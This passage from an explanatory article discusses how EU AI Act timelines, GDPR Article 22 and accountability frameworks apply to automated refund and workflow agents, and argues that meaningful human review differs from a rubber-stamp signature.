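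These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope notes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. The law cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities' procedures as part of the background.

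Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This could matter a good deal for workflow agents, because a company may keep the same steps for years but replace the model inside them every few months, and it isn't obvious when that becomes a significant change in design.

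The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These rules apply regardless of how accurate the system is. A refused 40-dollar refund may well be too small to count as significant, although a customer could argue that refusing money the shop owes her has a legal effect.

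Having a clerk click "confirm" on 200 refusals an hour does not stop those decisions from being "solely" automated. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The right to contest a decision also covers cases that an approval gate may miss, such as the shop's refusals. A customer who is wrongly refused can demand that the clerk review the decision, and will have a good idea of what went wrong. But the shop will hear only from customers who know they can ask for a review and think it worth the trouble.

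### Catching errors and answering for them

Human oversight can reduce errors, or it can establish who is responsible for them. A check reduces errors only if the reviewer changes some wrong outcomes, which a shop can measure by planting errors. Responsibility means a particular person or organisation has to explain a decision, correct it and perhaps pay for it. Making someone responsible can be worthwhile even if the reviewer rarely finds a mistake, because a customer needs someone to complain to.

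IMDA holds that organisations and the people who oversee their agents remain accountable for what the agents do. The accounting firm PwC Singapore divides up this responsibility for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. The project owner answers for the whole system, including its responsible use and suitable oversight, but does not read every draft. A risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the system and manage changes to the model, and subject specialists check each draft for errors and approve it.

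Fixed steps can help an organisation account for its decisions even where they don't make those decisions more accurate. Salesforce argues that "the agent decided" is not a defensible answer in a compliance review, and that an organisation has to show which procedure it followed for a given transaction. A script leaves such a record, but the record would look equally orderly whether a refusal was correct or wrongful.

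The automated check that Anthropic tested stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but Anthropic or the developer has to answer for those it missed, because nobody can hold the check itself to account.

Organisations run into trouble when they treat a signature as proof that someone checked. Suppose the shop's manager has to clear 300 refund requests in an hour, along with her other work. She has less than 12 seconds for each, which is enough time to sign but not to read the customer's message. If a wrong payment goes out under her name, the shop can blame her, but the next manager will have the same workload.
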